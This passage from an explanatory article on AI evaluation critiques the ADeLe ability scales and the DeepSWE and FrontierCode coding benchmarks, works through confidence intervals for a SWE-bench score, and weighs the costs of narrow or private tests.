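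Microsoft's article on the method, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to come from Zhou and colleagues' scores of 0.88 and 0.87 for these models, which are for familiar tasks. The scores on new tasks were 0.85 and 0.84, and none of these scores is the share of correct predictions.

Good predictions also don't prove that the 18 scales correspond to real, separate abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the ratings predicted results about as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team adds that the initial choice of abilities matters little if researchers then build predictive models and select the most relevant abilities. So a scale labelled "critical thinking" can help predict results without being a validated measure of critical thinking.

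The team has a good argument against relying on factor analysis instead. Factor analysis works from differences between models, so it can't detect an ability that all current models share, and its results change as new models join the sample. An ADeLe profile needs only one model's results. However, level 4 in logic may not be as demanding as level 4 in social reasoning. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to make the scales comparable by tying them to the share of the world's population that would succeed. On a scale with base 10, a question that one person in 100 could answer is at level 2. But the researchers estimate those shares with the help of a language model.

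The team also used ADeLe to check 14 benchmarks. For each one, it counted the abilities the makers claimed to measure, those the benchmark actually measured, and the overlap. SciBench had the most overlap, at 40%, and nine benchmarks, including the law school admission test LSAT, had none. This is useful evidence that benchmark labels are unreliable, but the standard is harsh, because an exam that draws on several abilities at once can still predict who will do well on a course that needs them all.

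The first version of ADeLe covers only text, has few questions at the highest level, and predates current agents. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies ADeLe to jobs by matching them with AI profiles, but for now it measures how important an ability is to a task, not how much of it the task demands. A cashier, for example, needs arithmetic, but the sums are easy. Even with better ratings, researchers would have to check the predictions against what happens when companies deploy the systems.

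### Coding tests with new tasks and new standards

DeepSWE uses 113 tasks written from scratch for 91 active open-source projects, so there was no earlier pull request for a model to remember. The descriptions are short compared with the amount of code a solution needs. The handwritten tests check what the software visibly does. For the pylint task, whose hidden tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned, a test of this kind would check only whether the tool draws the right diagram. Some of DeepSWE's descriptions still leave out a requirement, and models may train on the tasks in future.

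FrontierCode changes the definition of success to code that maintainers would merge. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and set the criteria. Automated checks cover some criteria, and an AI judge assesses qualities that are hard to check automatically. According to Berndt and colleagues, a submission receives a weighted score, but it scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as blocking.

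These criteria address the gap METR found between passing tests and being fit to merge, but Berndt and colleagues point out that the scores still need to be validated as a measure of code quality. Even a fairly accurate judge could distort the results. If a good patch has to meet five blocking criteria, and the judge wrongly fails it on each one 3% of the time, about 14% of good patches will score zero. One way to validate the judge would be to have maintainers review the same patches without seeing its grades. Each patch would need several reviewers because maintainers also disagree with one another.

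Berndt and colleagues plan to study whether programs that analyse code without running it could do some of the judge's work. The evidence for the quality measures they are considering comes from Java classes, so it may not apply to other languages. They also want benchmarks to show how AI tools affect a project over the long term, which neither a test nor a single review can do.

### Rewriting a claim about SWE-bench

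Someone who claims "The model scores 80% on SWE-bench, so it can do most software engineering" leaves out the version of SWE-bench and the scaffold, and treats a share of test tasks as a share of a profession's work. If the model passed 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of 80%, or 76.5% to 83.5%.

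This interval covers only the random variation in which tasks were chosen, and it assumes that the 500 tasks were drawn independently from a larger population. But nearly half come from Django, so their results are related. If the 500 tasks came from ten projects of equal size, and results within a project had a correlation of just 0.05, the interval would widen to about 73.5% to 86.5%.

The calculation uses only the numbers 400 and 500, so it would give the same interval if half the tests were faulty or the model had memorised every fix. Running more tasks of the same kind would not remove these errors. The interval also leaves out differences in how people prepare and submit models. Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model explained about 9% of the relevant variation on the Open LLM Leaderboard, more than the model's architecture did. Some of that 9% may reflect real differences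 in training.

A supported version of the claim might read:

> The model resolved 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (80%; 95% interval 76.5% to 83.5% if the tasks are treated as a random sample), with one attempt per task, a command-line scaffold and no internet access. Most of the tasks are small, well-described bug fixes in popular Python projects, and some of the fixes may have been in the model's training data. "Resolved" means that the patch passed the hidden tests, some of which are faulty. No maintainer reviewed the patches. The result is evidence that the model can fix many bugs of this kind, but it does not show how much of a software engineer's job the model could do.

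A full report would add the exact model version, the date and the limits on time and tokens. Further evidence would allow a stronger claim. For example, if maintainers reviewed the patches, the report could include how many were fit to merge.

A company could instead directly measure what it cares about. Suppose it tries the model on 60 of its own recent bugs, chosen at random, and its engineers accept 33 of the patches. The acceptance rate is 55%, with an interval from about 42% to 68%. This estimate is much less precise than the SWE-bench result, but it is better evidence about how the model will do on the company's bugs.

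Claims from trials of AI at work need similar care. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests wordings such as "Assignment to AI assistance caused an average change of", followed by the estimate and its interval. It warns against writing that AI improves something without defining the treatment, the effect being estimated and the study period. To interpret a result as a change in productivity, researchers need evidence that they measured productivity and not just a stand-in such as lines of code.

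### The costs of narrower and more private tests

Precise claims are harder to compare. If two companies each test a different model on their own bugs, nobody can tell from the results which model is better. Readers could adjust for some of the differences if benchmarks described their tasks in the same way, but benchmarks record different details. Of the seven coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues checked for such details, four record the programming language of each task and two record its difficulty.

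Carefully made tests also tend to be small, because experts have to write and check every task. With DeepSWE's 113 tasks, the 95% confidence interval around a pass rate of 80% would be about 7.4 percentage points either way, about twice as wide as with 500 tasks.

A tightly defined test can also miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. Zhou and colleagues were surprised that models trained to reason step by step also seemed better at working out what other people believe and want. They noticed this only because their questions covered such a wide range, and only about 300 of them tested that ability. Broad collections of tasks are therefore worth keeping for exploration, even if their averages don't support precise claims.

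Keeping tasks private protects a test from contamination but makes its faults harder to find. Berndt and colleagues had to leave FrontierCode out of part of their analysis because its data are not public. Auditors found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro only because they could read them. Benchmark makers can publish some tasks and keep comparable ones private, then check whether models do much better on the public set. They can also let an independent auditor read the private tasks, though everyone else then has to trust the auditor.
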